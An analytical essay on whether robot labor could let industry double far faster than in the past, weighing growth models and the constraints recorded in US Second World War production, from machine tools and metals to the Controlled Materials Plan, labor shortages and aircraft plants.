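# Whether robot labor could break the historical limits on industrial expansion

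## What limits how fast industry can grow

Industrial expansion is growth in what a country's factories, mines, power stations and construction firms can produce. Economists describe its speed with a growth rate or a doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate. At a continuously compounded growth rate of g per year, the doubling time is 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, which implies growth of about 4.6 percent a year. Doubling every year would require a growth rate of 69 percent.

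Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 argue that industry could come close to that yearly doubling once robots can do all physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that a country gains little today from reinvesting more of its output, because it can build more machines and factories but not the people to run them. Factories could make robots that replace workers, and the economy could then put most of its output into building more factories, machines and robots.

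Sceptics reply that past expansions ran short of materials, energy, equipment and coordination, which more workers would not have supplied. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that "weak links" limit the growth explosion, because when tasks depend on each other, the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions whether a lack of capable workers is the main obstacle to futuristic technologies, and notes that almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular one would be to build.

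The mathematics behind the fast estimates goes back to John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he first read at Princeton in 1932. It describes an economy whose industries make goods out of each other's goods, reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life, and can expand labor and natural resources "in unlimited quantities". The fastest steady growth rate then depends only on technology. If such an economy makes 1.5 tons of steel for every ton it uses, but only 1.2 machines for every machine it uses, it can expand by 20 percent per period, and by more only if it shifts effort from steel to machines. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) offered a way to expand labor like this, by letting computers take over human jobs. In his model, the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 18 months. However, the model makes new capital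 usable instantly, and the speed-up depends heavily on computer prices that halve every two years. With those prices constant, his formula gives growth of about 4.3 percent a year, the rate the economy started from. A later essay, Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, argues that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months while people multiply far more slowly, so an economy that made its workers in factories might double every month or so. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this argument to particular industries in a 2023 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He described car plants converting to robot production and a robot population that doubles in under a year, and later in months. A longer interview by Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part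 1)*, discussed objections, including some about the speed of doubling.

Standard growth theory treats machines and workers as complements, and a little arithmetic shows what follows. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write output as

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is capital, L is labor, A and B measure how productive each is, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. A negative ρ means that they replace each other badly. Take ρ = −1 and set AK and BL both at 100. Output is then 50. Double the machines and output rises to 67; add machines without end and it never passes 100, because there is nobody to run them. But the formula is symmetrical. Unlimited workers with the same old machines also bring output to 100 at most. In this example free labor doubles output once, and all growth after that has to come from more capital.

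Economists call an economy in which only capital limits output an AK model. Ignoring wear, it grows at the rate sA, where s is the share of output it reinvests and A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If each dollar yields 50 cents a year, an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output, roughly the share Binder gives for today's economy, grows at 10 percent a year and doubles in seven years. If it reinvests everything, it doubles in 17 months. Much of the speed in the fast estimates therefore comes from reinvestment. Robots make that reinvestment worthwhile but do not carry it out by themselves, and building the new capital takes time.

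### One product, one industry, the whole capital stock

People discussing fast growth often confuse the output of one product, the capacity of one industry and the size of the whole capital stock, which is all the buildings, machines and infrastructure used in production. A plant that adds a night shift raises its output without adding capacity. A car plant that switches to making robots raises the robot industry's capacity, but the country has no more factories than before. The capital stock grows only when new construction and machinery exceed what is needed to replace worn-out capital.

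Suppose a country has 100 equal factories, one of which makes robots. Its builders and machine makers can put up five factories a year, but three of those replace old ones, so the total grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years. Demand for robots then surges, and the country starts converting other factories to make them, which takes six months per factory. It converts one in the first half-year, two in the next, then four, and after three years 64 factories make robots. Robot output has doubled every six months, but the country has only about 106 factories in total and makes far fewer cars, refrigerators and other goods. A seventh doubling would require 128 robot factories, more than the country has of all kinds. Once there are no more factories to convert, robot output can grow only as fast as the country can build new ones.

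Shulman suggests in his interview that carmakers could switch to making robots, and he cites the conversion of American industry in the Second World War as a precedent. Robot makers produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while carmakers produce more than 60 million cars. Judging by weight, he estimates that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. Going from half a million robots a year to a billion takes eleven doublings, which could all happen within an industry that makes up 2 or 3 percent of the economy. Weight is a generous measure, though, because firms now make robot hands, which Shulman identifies as the scarcest part, only in very small runs.

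Growth rates look more impressive when an industry starts small, even if there is no existing capacity to convert. Suppose a fully automated sector starts at 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year while the rest of the economy stands still. The sector needs between six and seven years to match the rest, and only then has total output doubled. Outside investment can shorten this time, and the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's longer technical series, includes it in a similar model. For the actual transition, Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, but expects electricity generation, which is already large and capital-intensive, to take about four years to double the first time, and production as a whole to take several years.

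Doubling the entire industrial stock quickly also raises capital costs in a way that doubling one product does not. A firm today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. Shulman points out that if the whole industrial system has to double within one year, most of the return has to come in that first year, so the capital cost of each unit rises about tenfold. He expects larger scale, better designs and the disappearance of wages to offset the increase. He gave this rough estimate in conversation, and his doubling times hold only if the offset is large.

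### The possible constraints

At any moment, one input, or a few together, limits output. Economists call this the binding constraint, and only more of it would raise output immediately. Eight possible constraints recur in industrial expansions.

- Workers: a plant or a building site cannot fill its jobs.
- Working hours: the jobs are filled, but the machines stand idle at night and on weekends. A single 40-hour shift covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week.
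- Skill: there are enough people, but too few who can set up a machine, read a drawing or find a fault. Shulman argues that even in an advanced factory a worker spends much of the time looking and deciding, so skill can run short where hands do not.
- Materials: steel, copper, rubber or chemicals arrive too slowly or in too small amounts.
- Energy: the plant cannot get enough electricity or fuel, or has to wait for a connection to the grid.
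- Equipment: the plant needs machine tools, cranes or furnaces that other firms have yet to build. Lead times, by the account in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, run from weeks for standard machinery to more than a year for specialized items.
- The time physical processes take: concrete hardens and hot equipment cools at a pace that no crew can change much. Robots could shorten maintenance stops and tool changes, but cutting tools would still wear out.
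- Coordination: parts arrive in the wrong order, a late design change spoils finished work, or each of two firms waits for the other to invest first.

These limits interact. A second shift uses up steel twice as fast, so relieving a shortage of working hours can cause a shortage of materials a month later. It is therefore risky to attribute the pace of a whole expansion to a single limit, since the main limit may differ between the first six months and the third year.

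### Direct and indirect labor constraints

A direct labor constraint is a shortage of workers, hours or skill at the place of production. An indirect labor constraint appears to a factory manager as a shortage of equipment or material, but it is caused by a shortage of workers further up the supply chain.

A shortage of equipment can result from a shortage of labor at the company that makes it. Suppose a gearbox factory wants to double its output. It has enough floor space, steel and job applicants, but it needs twenty more grinding machines, and the manufacturer quotes a wait of eighteen months. Hiring more workers at the gearbox factory would not help. But if half the manufacturer's workshop is empty because it cannot find machinists, who take years to train, skilled robots working there would shorten the wait.

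If a machine tool manufacturer has plenty of machinists but is waiting for iron castings, and the foundry's furnaces already run day and night, extra workers at either firm would achieve little. The foundry needs another furnace, but a labor shortage may still delay that if the furnace builder doesn't have enough welders.

People make all equipment with other equipment, as in von Neumann's circular model, so tracing a shortage back far enough nearly always leads to a shortage of workers. Believers in rapid growth can therefore call almost any historical bottleneck a labor constraint, while sceptics can stop at the first step and call it a shortage of machines. They disagree partly about how long to allow for extra labor to increase the supply of machines, so the dispute is tractable only if they set a time limit. For example, Binder says that the machine tools for building more robots are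 in short supply. That shortage matters a great deal in the first year of a robot boom, but possibly very little in the fifth.

### A test with two time limits

The test for each historical or present-day case is whether output would have been higher after three months, and whether it would have been higher after two years, if a free supply of skilled, tireless workers had appeared on the first day at the plant and at every firm that supplies it. These workers would bring no machines, materials, fuel or inventions.

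Of the two horizons, three months is too short to build a new factory, while two years is usually long enough. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a large plant takes about six months to build under the best current practice, and that most take one to two years. Three months is enough to add shifts, clear a backlog of repairs and take delivery of some standard machinery. Within two years, extra workers could also have put up buildings, made machine tools and used them.

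| Higher after three months? | Higher after two years? | Likely constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Direct labor: idle machines were waiting for people, hours or skill |
| No | Yes | Indirect labor: workers could have made the missing equipment or material, given time |
| Yes | No | Labor at first, then a fixed supply of materials or energy that the extra work used up |
| No | No | Materials, energy, physical processes or coordination that labor could not relieve in time |

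What limited industrial growth in the past has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Unfilled vacancies alongside idle machines suggest a shortage of direct labor. If a plant already ran around the clock and stopped whenever deliveries failed, the limit was probably its supplies, and the next question is why the supplier failed to deliver. The Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* describes a survey of American factories that compares each plant's actual production with what it could produce at full capacity and under emergency conditions, and collects the reasons for any shortfall from full capacity. Those reasons come from the plant itself, however, and a manager who reports a shortage of parts may not know that the parts maker is short of machinists.

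The test also assumes the best case for robots, with workers that cost nothing, need no charging or repair, and arrive everywhere at once. In reality, the first robots will come from factories that face all eight constraints. A "no" under these assumptions is therefore strong evidence against a labor explanation, but a "yes" doesn't show how soon enough robots could have been available.

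## United States war production, 1940–1945

Total American output of munitions (aircraft, ships, guns, ammunition, vehicles and military electronics) rose about twentyfold between 1940 and 1943, doubling roughly every eight months. The agencies that ran the production program recorded what they were short of, which changed almost every year. Their records make it possible to date each constraint and apply the two-horizon test to it.

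Most of the yearly figures below come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the civilian agency that directed the program. The figures for machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal parts, come from *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study of past mobilizations written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
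|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions output ($ billion, 1943 unit costs) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| New plants, equipment and other facilities ($ billion) | 16.7 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 9.3 |
| Machine tool output ($ million) | 775 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 497 |
| Aluminum ingot (million pounds) | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 |
| Steel ingot (million tons) | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Refined copper (thousand tons) | 1,296 | 1,402 | 1,402 | 1,313 |
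| Unemployed (million) | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Armed forces (million) | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Labor force, including armed forces (million) | 55.7 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

Between 1941 and 1944 munitions output rose sevenfold, but steel output rose only 8 percent and total national product about 22 percent. Most of the expansion came from shifting metal, workers and factories out of civilian production. Consumer purchases of durable goods fell by more than 60 percent.

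The stock of plant and machinery grew far more slowly than the flow of weapons. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) estimates that government-owned plants added 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. If private capital held steady, total manufacturing capital grew by almost 40 percent in those three years, a rate that would double it in about six years. That was very fast for a capital stock, but far slower than doubling in eight months.

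### Plant and machine tools, 1940–1941

When France fell in June 1940, the United States had few factories that could make modern weapons. *War Production in 1944* (Krug 1945) reports that the first critical shortages were of new buildings and machine tools. Machine tool builders produced $200 million worth in 1939, more than twice that in 1940, $775 million in 1941 and a peak of $1.3 billion in 1942. Spending on new facilities also peaked in 1942, and the federal government paid for about two thirds of it. By 1944 most of the plants had their equipment, and machine tool output had fallen by more than half.

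A lack of investment guarantees and government orders also slowed expansion in this phase. Reed and colleagues explain that companies hesitated to build for a war that might never come unless the government guaranteed their investment. Critics attacked the aluminum producer Alcoa for expanding too slowly up to 1941. Once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk, it built new plants and tripled production by 1943, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's *The Paradox of Planning* (1996). Government orders were also still small. By Field's estimate, barely 5 percent of real defense spending from 1940 to the end of the war came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

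Ordinary labor was plentiful. Five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941 (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). People sometimes arrived before there was work for them. When DuPont began a gunpowder plant near a town of 800 people in southern Indiana, the population grew to 15,000, and a wartime chronicler described crowds of newcomers with neither jobs nor housing (quoted in Landon-Lane and Rockoff).

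If unlimited skilled workers had appeared in June 1940, munitions output would hardly have been higher three months later, because most of the plants did not exist yet. Output probably would have been higher after two years, because those workers could have put up buildings faster and made more machine tools. This suggests that a shortage of skilled labor limited output indirectly, since the unemployed could have filled the unskilled jobs. This reasoning also assumes that someone would have ordered the extra weapons, which is doubtful for the period before Pearl Harbor.

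It is harder to say how far a shortage of machinists explains the machine tool shortage. Machine tool builders' output rose 120 percent in 1940 alone. New workshops could hardly have been built and brought into production that quickly, so much of the increase probably came from running existing workshops for longer hours or from other firms taking on some of the work. If so, adding skilled workers on second and third shifts did raise output, and adding more might have raised it further. Reed and colleagues note in a footnote that existing producers may fail to find enough skilled workers for a second or third shift early in a mobilization. But they offer this as a general caution, qualified with "perhaps", and do not tie it to the machine tool builders of 1940.

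By 1942 the builders may already have been running their machines around the clock, in which case additional machinists would have had to wait for additional machines. Parts shortages could also delay the builders. Krug reports that in 1944, when heavy ammunition plants needed new tools, the board and the Army had to speed up the flow of components to the tool builders. The three-month answer for machine tools depends on how many hours a week the builders ran their machines in 1940 and 1941, and how many machinists' jobs they could not fill. It remains open because output in dollars doesn't measure either.

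### Metals and the feasibility dispute, 1942

As the new machines came into use, factories could use metal faster than mines, smelters and mills could supply it. Krug places the metal shortage after the machine tool shortage, but the two overlapped. He writes that the country had too little of almost everything in 1942, and that for the first 20 months after Pearl Harbor more items were behind schedule than on schedule.

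The government's system for distributing metal made the shortage worse. Officials rated each contract by urgency, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. But an official who gave a contract the top rating, A-1, could not be blamed if it ran late, and main contractors could rate their own orders to subcontractors. As a result, nearly every order was rated A-1, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that the rating became merely a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ratings above them.

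The military production program behind the scramble may have been too big to carry out. In March 1942 Simon Kuznets, an economist at the War Production Board, compared the armed services' demands with what the economy could produce, at the request of Robert Nathan, who chaired the board's planning committee. According to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's history of the dispute, Kuznets started from national output, subtracted what civilians could not do without, and checked what remained against the supply of raw materials, industrial facilities and labor.

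Materials, machine tools and labor all fell short. For 1942 he expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder, and the 1943 program looked impossible because there was too little copper, zinc, steel, aluminum and other materials. Some types of machine tools were so scarce that supplying the number required in 1942 would take more than two years. The program also needed more labor for factories, farms and the armed forces combined than the country had.

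Nathan concluded that the services should stretch their 1942 goals out through 1943, which meant putting off a major invasion of Europe until at least 1944. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, answered that the data were unreliable and that economists and statisticians had no knowledge of production. He recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men."

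The economists' argument was about proportion as much as size. The Army counted finished weapons, whereas the board's staff counted the steel, copper, aluminum and rubber that went into them. If every agency pursued its own targets, the country could end up with tanks that had no treads and aircraft that had no spark plugs, in HistoryNet's illustration. More workers would not have helped, because no number of them can finish a tank without treads. After two weeks of argument in the autumn of 1942, the services agreed to keep their targets close to estimated maximum production, and the board agreed to a new system for sharing out metals. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) argues that the dispute also affected the size of the armed forces. The services had wanted 14 million people and got 12 million at the peak.

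Aluminum output rose by two thirds in 1943, and by the end of that year the country had more than it could use. The services had lowered their targets by then, so the surplus does not clearly show that Kuznets's forecast was too pessimistic.

Extra labor in the spring of 1942 would have done little for metal supplies within three months, because the mills and smelters lacked capacity. It could even have worsened shortages, since building new plants used steel that weapons also needed. The War Production Board found that the end of the construction boom released men and resources that made it possible to raise output of both raw materials and munitions. Over two years, the effect of extra labor would have varied by material. Aluminum output nearly tripled between 1941 and 1943 as new plants opened, and more skilled builders and equipment makers could presumably have opened some of them sooner.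 Steel would have taken longer to respond, because its output grew slowly even under wartime pressure. The country had to import natural rubber and tin ore, so extra American labor could at best have made substitutes for them.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942. It ran the Plan on a trial basis from April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. An earlier scheme had tried to have the board itself decide how much of a long list of materials each manufacturer could buy, and the board did not have the staff to do it. The new Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum. As Landon-Lane and Rockoff set it out, it worked like this:

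1. Seven "claimant agencies", among them the War Department, the Navy and the office for civilian supplies, told the board how much of each metal their programs needed.
2. The board compared these claims with its own estimate of supply.
3. A committee of the board gave each agency a monthly allotment, and the agency had to cut its program to fit.
4. The agency divided its metal among its main contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which served as a ration ticket.
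5. Contractors passed the numbers on to their subcontractors along with their orders, until the numbers reached a mill, which honored them.
6. The mills reported their shipments to the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Manufacturers that sold to many kinds of customers on the open market got their metal directly from the board.

Allotting only three metals was supposed to be enough because an agency that received less steel would have to plan fewer ships or tanks, and would then need fewer workers and less of everything else. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The board expected a supply of 15.4 million tons but allotted 16.7 million, about 85 percent of the request. It may have allotted more than it expected the mills to make in order to keep them under pressure.

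The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to become compulsory after it was announced, partly because skilled office workers were scarce. Ferdinand Eberstadt, the investment banker who designed the plan, kept files on it that are almost entirely about staffing, because few people who understood materials control were willing to move to Washington. Robots that could do all physical work would not have filled those office jobs.

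### Whether the Plan broke the bottlenecks

Most histories credit the Plan with rescuing war production. In the most influential, published in 1951, Eliot Janeway pointed out that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942, without the Plan, to nearly $60 billion in 1943, with it, and concluded that the Plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." HistoryNet likewise says the compromise that produced the Plan averted a potentially crippling defect. On this view, the main constraint was coordination, and the right allocation system removed it.

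Landon-Lane and Rockoff examined the same growth month by month and found that the Plan's apparent effect largely disappeared. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the Plan became compulsory in July 1943. War output rose only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year, according to Kuznets's own estimates.

They also ran statistical tests for dates at which the trend in output changed. Total munitions output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and began to decline after December 1943. The index rose by about 0.65 points a month before the first of these dates and by 4.35 points a month between them. They found no change in the trend of total output in the months around the Plan's introduction. Ammunition was the only category that sped up in 1943, and it did so in February, two months before the trial began. In a further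 regression, the Plan's effect on monthly growth was slightly positive for most categories but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminum output in October, and both then fell because customers ordered less. Agencies and contractors also left some of their allotments unused, which suggests that the metals were no longer desperately scarce. For a time, the office that allocated aluminum parts to aircraft makers got around the Plan by overstating its needs and not cutting production when it received less.

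Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the announcement of the Plan in November 1942 helped before the Plan took effect, because the board had little credibility by then and news of coming rationing would have encouraged firms to hoard. They also think it unlikely that the Plan prevented a later collapse in output, since a factory with trained workers and secure suppliers can normally keep going as long as orders come in.

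Landon-Lane and Rockoff's own explanation is time-to-build. High prices and guaranteed contracts set off a rush into war production, which they compare to the California gold rush, and weapons came as soon as the new plants were ready. The dates fit this explanation, since spending on facilities peaked in 1942 and munitions output peaked toward the end of 1943. The War Production Board also reported that large projects planned one to two years earlier were coming into operation around that time. But they do not measure how long individual plants took to build, so their case against the Plan is stronger than their case for time-to-build. The Plan's late arrival also does not mean that the earlier confusion was harmless. Gropman notes that the government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to set up all its supervising agencies, and argues that a better-run effort could have produced more weapons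 sooner.

Robot labor is more likely to help if expansion was limited by the time needed to build plants than if it was limited by a failure of coordination. Part of that time is construction work, which more skilled workers could have done around the clock. The rest is spent waiting for steel and machinery, which every other war plant was also waiting for in 1942.

### Components and the fall in productivity, 1943

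By early 1943 the worst delays had moved to components, the parts and subassemblies that go into a finished weapon. Krug lists bearings, valves, small electric motors, diesel engines and crankshafts, and says components troubled the program for at least half of that year. Time's *Business Struggle for Power* describes Navy escort ships, high-octane gasoline plants and the synthetic rubber program all competing for the same parts. The head of the rubber program had to settle for 43.6 percent of what he had asked for.

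The War Production Board recorded the causes of parts shortages in most detail for 1944, and they differed from part to part. Crankshafts ran short because there were too few machines to finish them, and the problem eased when cuts in the aircraft program freed some machines. One type of bearing was scarce partly because factories could not find enough workers to make full use of their machines. Engine block castings needed both more foundry capacity and more skilled foundry workers. One company made most of the oil and water pumps and could not expand enough to supply everyone. The board credits an order fixing delivery schedules for critical parts with relieving much of a shortage of ball bearings.

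If the causes in 1943 were similar, a sudden supply of skilled workers would have raised output of some components, such as those bearings, within three months, along with output of the weapons held up by shortages of them. Crankshafts and pumps would have taken longer because new machines had to be built first. Within two years, the extra workers would probably have helped with nearly all components. But a weapon needs all its parts, and one tracked landing vehicle had 2,600, so total output would have depended on whichever part was slowest to recover.

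Shortages like these also wasted labor that the factories already had. Field (2023) finds in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth in total. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined. In his 2025 article, Field explains that he calculates its growth by subtracting 0.7 times the growth of labor and 0.3 times the growth of capital from the growth of output. He attributes the decline to sudden changes in what factories made, firms' behavior under shortages, and resources lost to enemy action. Firms hoarded scarce materials, and production kept stopping and starting. According to a passage from his book quoted in a review on Bunk, they sometimes hoarded workers too.

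This seems to contradict the figures for the munitions industry, where output per worker almost quadrupled between September 1941 and September 1943, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, while employment grew by only two thirds, from 6.1 to 10.2 million. But munitions makers started from a very low level, with new plants and untrained workers, and Field is measuring all of manufacturing, including experienced civilian industries that had to switch to unfamiliar products. A factory can get steadily better at making one bomber, stop to re-equip for the next model, and begin again at a much higher cost. Its costs fall most of the time, but it may be no more productive at the end.

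The wartime productivity figures are uncertain because the government was the only buyer of bombers, so nobody knows what a new one was worth compared with an old one. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24. If it was three times as good, the higher price was not inflation, and productivity did better than Field calculates. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument. Field considers the comparison between 1941 and 1948 safer because he counts both as peacetime years. It shows productivity falling 1.4 percent a year, after growing 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. But the shortages were mostly over by 1948, so this comparison cannot show how much they hurt productivity. Kuznets provides support for the wartime decline, estimating that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries in 1939.

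If Field is right, for part of the war American factories had more workers and machines than their suppliers could keep busy. Skilled robots in the final assembly plants would also have had to wait for parts. Robots further up the supply chain could have shortened the wait, though each change of model would still have required new tools and caused some lost production.

### Workers, 1944

Metals became plentiful in late 1943, and labor became the scarcest resource during 1944. The armed forces had taken almost ten million more people since 1941, yet civilian employment had grown by nearly three million, because the unemployed found jobs and large numbers of women, young people and older men went to work. Employment in munitions plants fell by about a million during 1944, while output stayed close to its peak.

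The War Production Board described the labor problem as many separate shortages, in particular skills, plants and towns, that came and went with military demand, rather than a general shortage of people. Programs behind schedule for lack of workers needed 150,000 to 250,000 at a time, roughly 2 percent of munitions employment. Pay was part of the problem. Foundry work was hot, dirty and badly paid, with a starting wage of about 65 cents an hour. Foundries lost workers to aircraft plants and shipyards while the War Labor Board controlled how much they could raise wages.

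Manpower policy therefore mostly steered people to the plants that needed them most. The War Manpower Commission, which managed the civilian workforce, capped employment at less urgent plants and sent job seekers to critical ones first. The draft, however, took workers away. In March 1944 draft officials canceled the deferments of men aged 18 to 26 unless they were certified key workers, and by the end of the year the Army was sending some 1,100 soldiers back to the foundries they had come from. The government also brought in several thousand workers from the West Indies, but housing problems and local prejudice kept foundries from making much use of them. The War Labor Board allowed more than 1,000 raises in foundries and forge shops. Plants that tied pay to output reported that production per hour rose by about 40 percent in the first 90 days, which suggests that part of the labor shortage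 came from pay that gave workers too little reason to work harder.

Longer hours made up for many of the missing workers. Steel mills employed 10 percent fewer people in 1944 than in 1943, but total hours fell by less than 2 percent and steel output rose slightly. In hard-coal mining, the average week rose from 38.8 hours in January to 41.5 in December. But plants that tried a ten-hour day saw more absence, illness and accidents, and the board settled on 48 hours a week as the best schedule for most work.

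This phase most clearly meets the three-month test. Late in 1944 the tire industry went from a six-day to a seven-day week, and output of heavy tires reached a record, so the machines had been idle one day in seven for lack of labor. Aluminum sheet mills had let workers go after the summer, when the war in Europe seemed nearly over and aircraft makers cut their orders sharply and used up their stocks. Orders jumped when the Germans counterattacked in December. The mills had plenty of raw aluminum but could not rebuild their workforce in time.

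The effect of unlimited labor over two years is less certain. Half of the country's aluminum ingot capacity was closed during 1944, and tireless workers could have run every munitions plant through the night. But new military orders were again tightening supplies of steel, copper and aluminum by the end of the year, and making more heavy tires already required new factories as well as longer hours. With unlimited labor, output would probably have risen quickly for some months before shortages of metals and factories limited it again.

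## Aircraft, Liberty ships and synthetic rubber

National totals don't show what held up production at individual factories, but three wartime industries left records detailed enough to examine this. The three depended on labor to different degrees. Airframe plants employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 three years later, most of them fitting parts together by hand. Shipyards also hired huge numbers of people, but they needed slipways, cranes and steel plate as well. Synthetic rubber came from chemical plants, which took a lot of equipment to build but few workers to run.

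### Aircraft plants under pressure

Before the war, skilled workers assembled each aircraft individually and in place. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labor to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941, but fewer than 20,000 by 1944. Economists have long attributed such gains to learning by doing, in which a plant improves as it builds more. But the armed forces gave more orders to the plants they expected to perform well, so experience and productivity would have gone together even if the plants had learned nothing from experience.

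Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found signs of this problem, since production lines with more experience had already been more productive over the preceding year. His data come from the monthly reports that aircraft makers had to file with the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and he treats each of the 204 combinations of plant and model as a production line. The reports give the hours of direct labor in the last plane each line delivered that month, including the hours suppliers spent on subassemblies. They also give each plant's floor space, which he uses to measure capital, and the hours worked on each shift.

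To isolate the effect of orders, Ilzetzki needed changes in demand unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. He sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. He then predicted each line's monthly output from the output of all other lines making the same type, and used only the predicted part, a method economists call instrumental variables. For example, after heavy losses in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, in August 1943, the Army concluded that its bombers needed fighter escorts, which raised demand for fighters from efficient and inefficient plants alike. The method would fail if commanders had chosen between bombers and fighters according to which was becoming easier to build, but government reports from the time attribute the changes to combat experience and military needs.

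Ilzetzki found that a 1 percent increase in orders raised a line's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount, even after he allowed for changes in shift work and spending on equipment. If orders rose 30 percent, productivity would rise about 10 percent, and the plant would still need about 18 percent more labor and capital to fill them. The size of the effect is uncertain; it was a fifth of a percent in Ilzetzki's earlier slides, *Learning by Necessity* (2021).

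Productivity responded most strongly to new orders in plants that were short of capacity. Ilzetzki measured the shortage mainly by comparing the hours a plant worked with the hours it would have worked if every shift had been as full as Monday morning's. For the same increase in orders, the gain in output per hour was about 60 percent larger in plants that were above the median on this measure at the start of the war than in the others, and the gain in total factor productivity was twice as large. He got similar results when he ranked plants by hours per worker, local wages or the government's list of areas short of labor. The abstract of his published article, *Learning by Necessity* (2024), also reports that the gains were concentrated in constrained plants.

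Ilzetzki argues that a plant with idle capacity can meet a new order by adding a shift. If a plant already runs nights and overtime, each additional plane is expensive to build, so the plant has more to gain from reorganizing. However, the constrained plants were also more than six years older on average. The result holds when he controls for age, but that check is weak. His 2024 appendix to *Learning by Necessity* reports a first-stage F-statistic of 3 for the check, and economists usually want at least 10 before they trust an instrument.

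These gains are compatible with Field's finding that manufacturing productivity as a whole fell during the war. Ilzetzki compares each line's growth with that of other lines, so his estimate leaves out the productivity lost in starting a new line. His slides show this loss at Douglas Aircraft when the company shifted production of its C-54 transport to a new plant.

### What the plants changed

The most visible change was in production methods. Plants began to use interchangeable parts and arrange machines in the order of the work. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for the first mention of each new technique at each plant. Nearly half the plants adopted at least one, and those plants averaged three. At Glenn L. Martin's factory in Baltimore, a conveyor line halved the labor hours on some subassemblies. Plants that built more aircraft tended to have adopted more techniques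 a year later, but only if they had been short of capacity at the start of the war. The count misses techniques those sources didn't mention, and Ilzetzki calls this evidence suggestive.

Plants also outsourced more work, with outside workshops' share of labor hours at the median plant rising from about 10 percent around the time of Pearl Harbor to 30 percent later. Constrained plants outsourced more when their orders rose, while the others hardly changed. Ilzetzki's draft estimates that each 1 percent of extra orders raised the outsourced share of hours by ten percentage points. That cannot be right for a plant whose orders doubled, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Outsourcing let companies in crowded cities use workers elsewhere, and Boeing at one point subcontracted about 40 percent of its work. But many executives told postwar researchers that subcontracting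 was more trouble than it was worth, and Ilzetzki cannot tell whether it raised productivity.

The third change was a campaign against absenteeism. The median plant lost 5 percent of its hours to absence at the start of 1943 and 9 percent that December. On the day after Christmas, 26 percent of Boeing's employees missed work. Companies sent nurses to workers' homes, paid for buses and childcare, and gave war bonds as prizes for perfect attendance. When orders rose, absence increased less at plants where people already worked long hours. Ilzetzki suggests that management's efforts explain the difference, though he has no plant-by-plant record of them. Better attendance doesn't necessarily raise his measure of productivity, which counts only the hours people worked.

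Outsourcing and attendance campaigns were largely ways of coping with a shortage of workers, and robots would have made much of this unnecessary. Shift records also show that the plants had room for much more labor. Even at its busiest, at the end of 1942, the median airframe plant used only 52 percent of its capacity by Ilzetzki's measure. Full night and weekend shifts could therefore have almost doubled the hours worked in the same buildings within three months. Output would have risen by much less, because aluminum and components were scarce.

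Unlimited labor might also have slowed the change in methods. Plants adopted line production partly because they could not find enough skilled workers. If pressure made plants reorganize, a plant with all the skilled workers it wanted could have kept building aircraft by hand. This would have helped at first, because line production needed new tools, but each aircraft would have taken far more labor to build, which matters unless robots are free.

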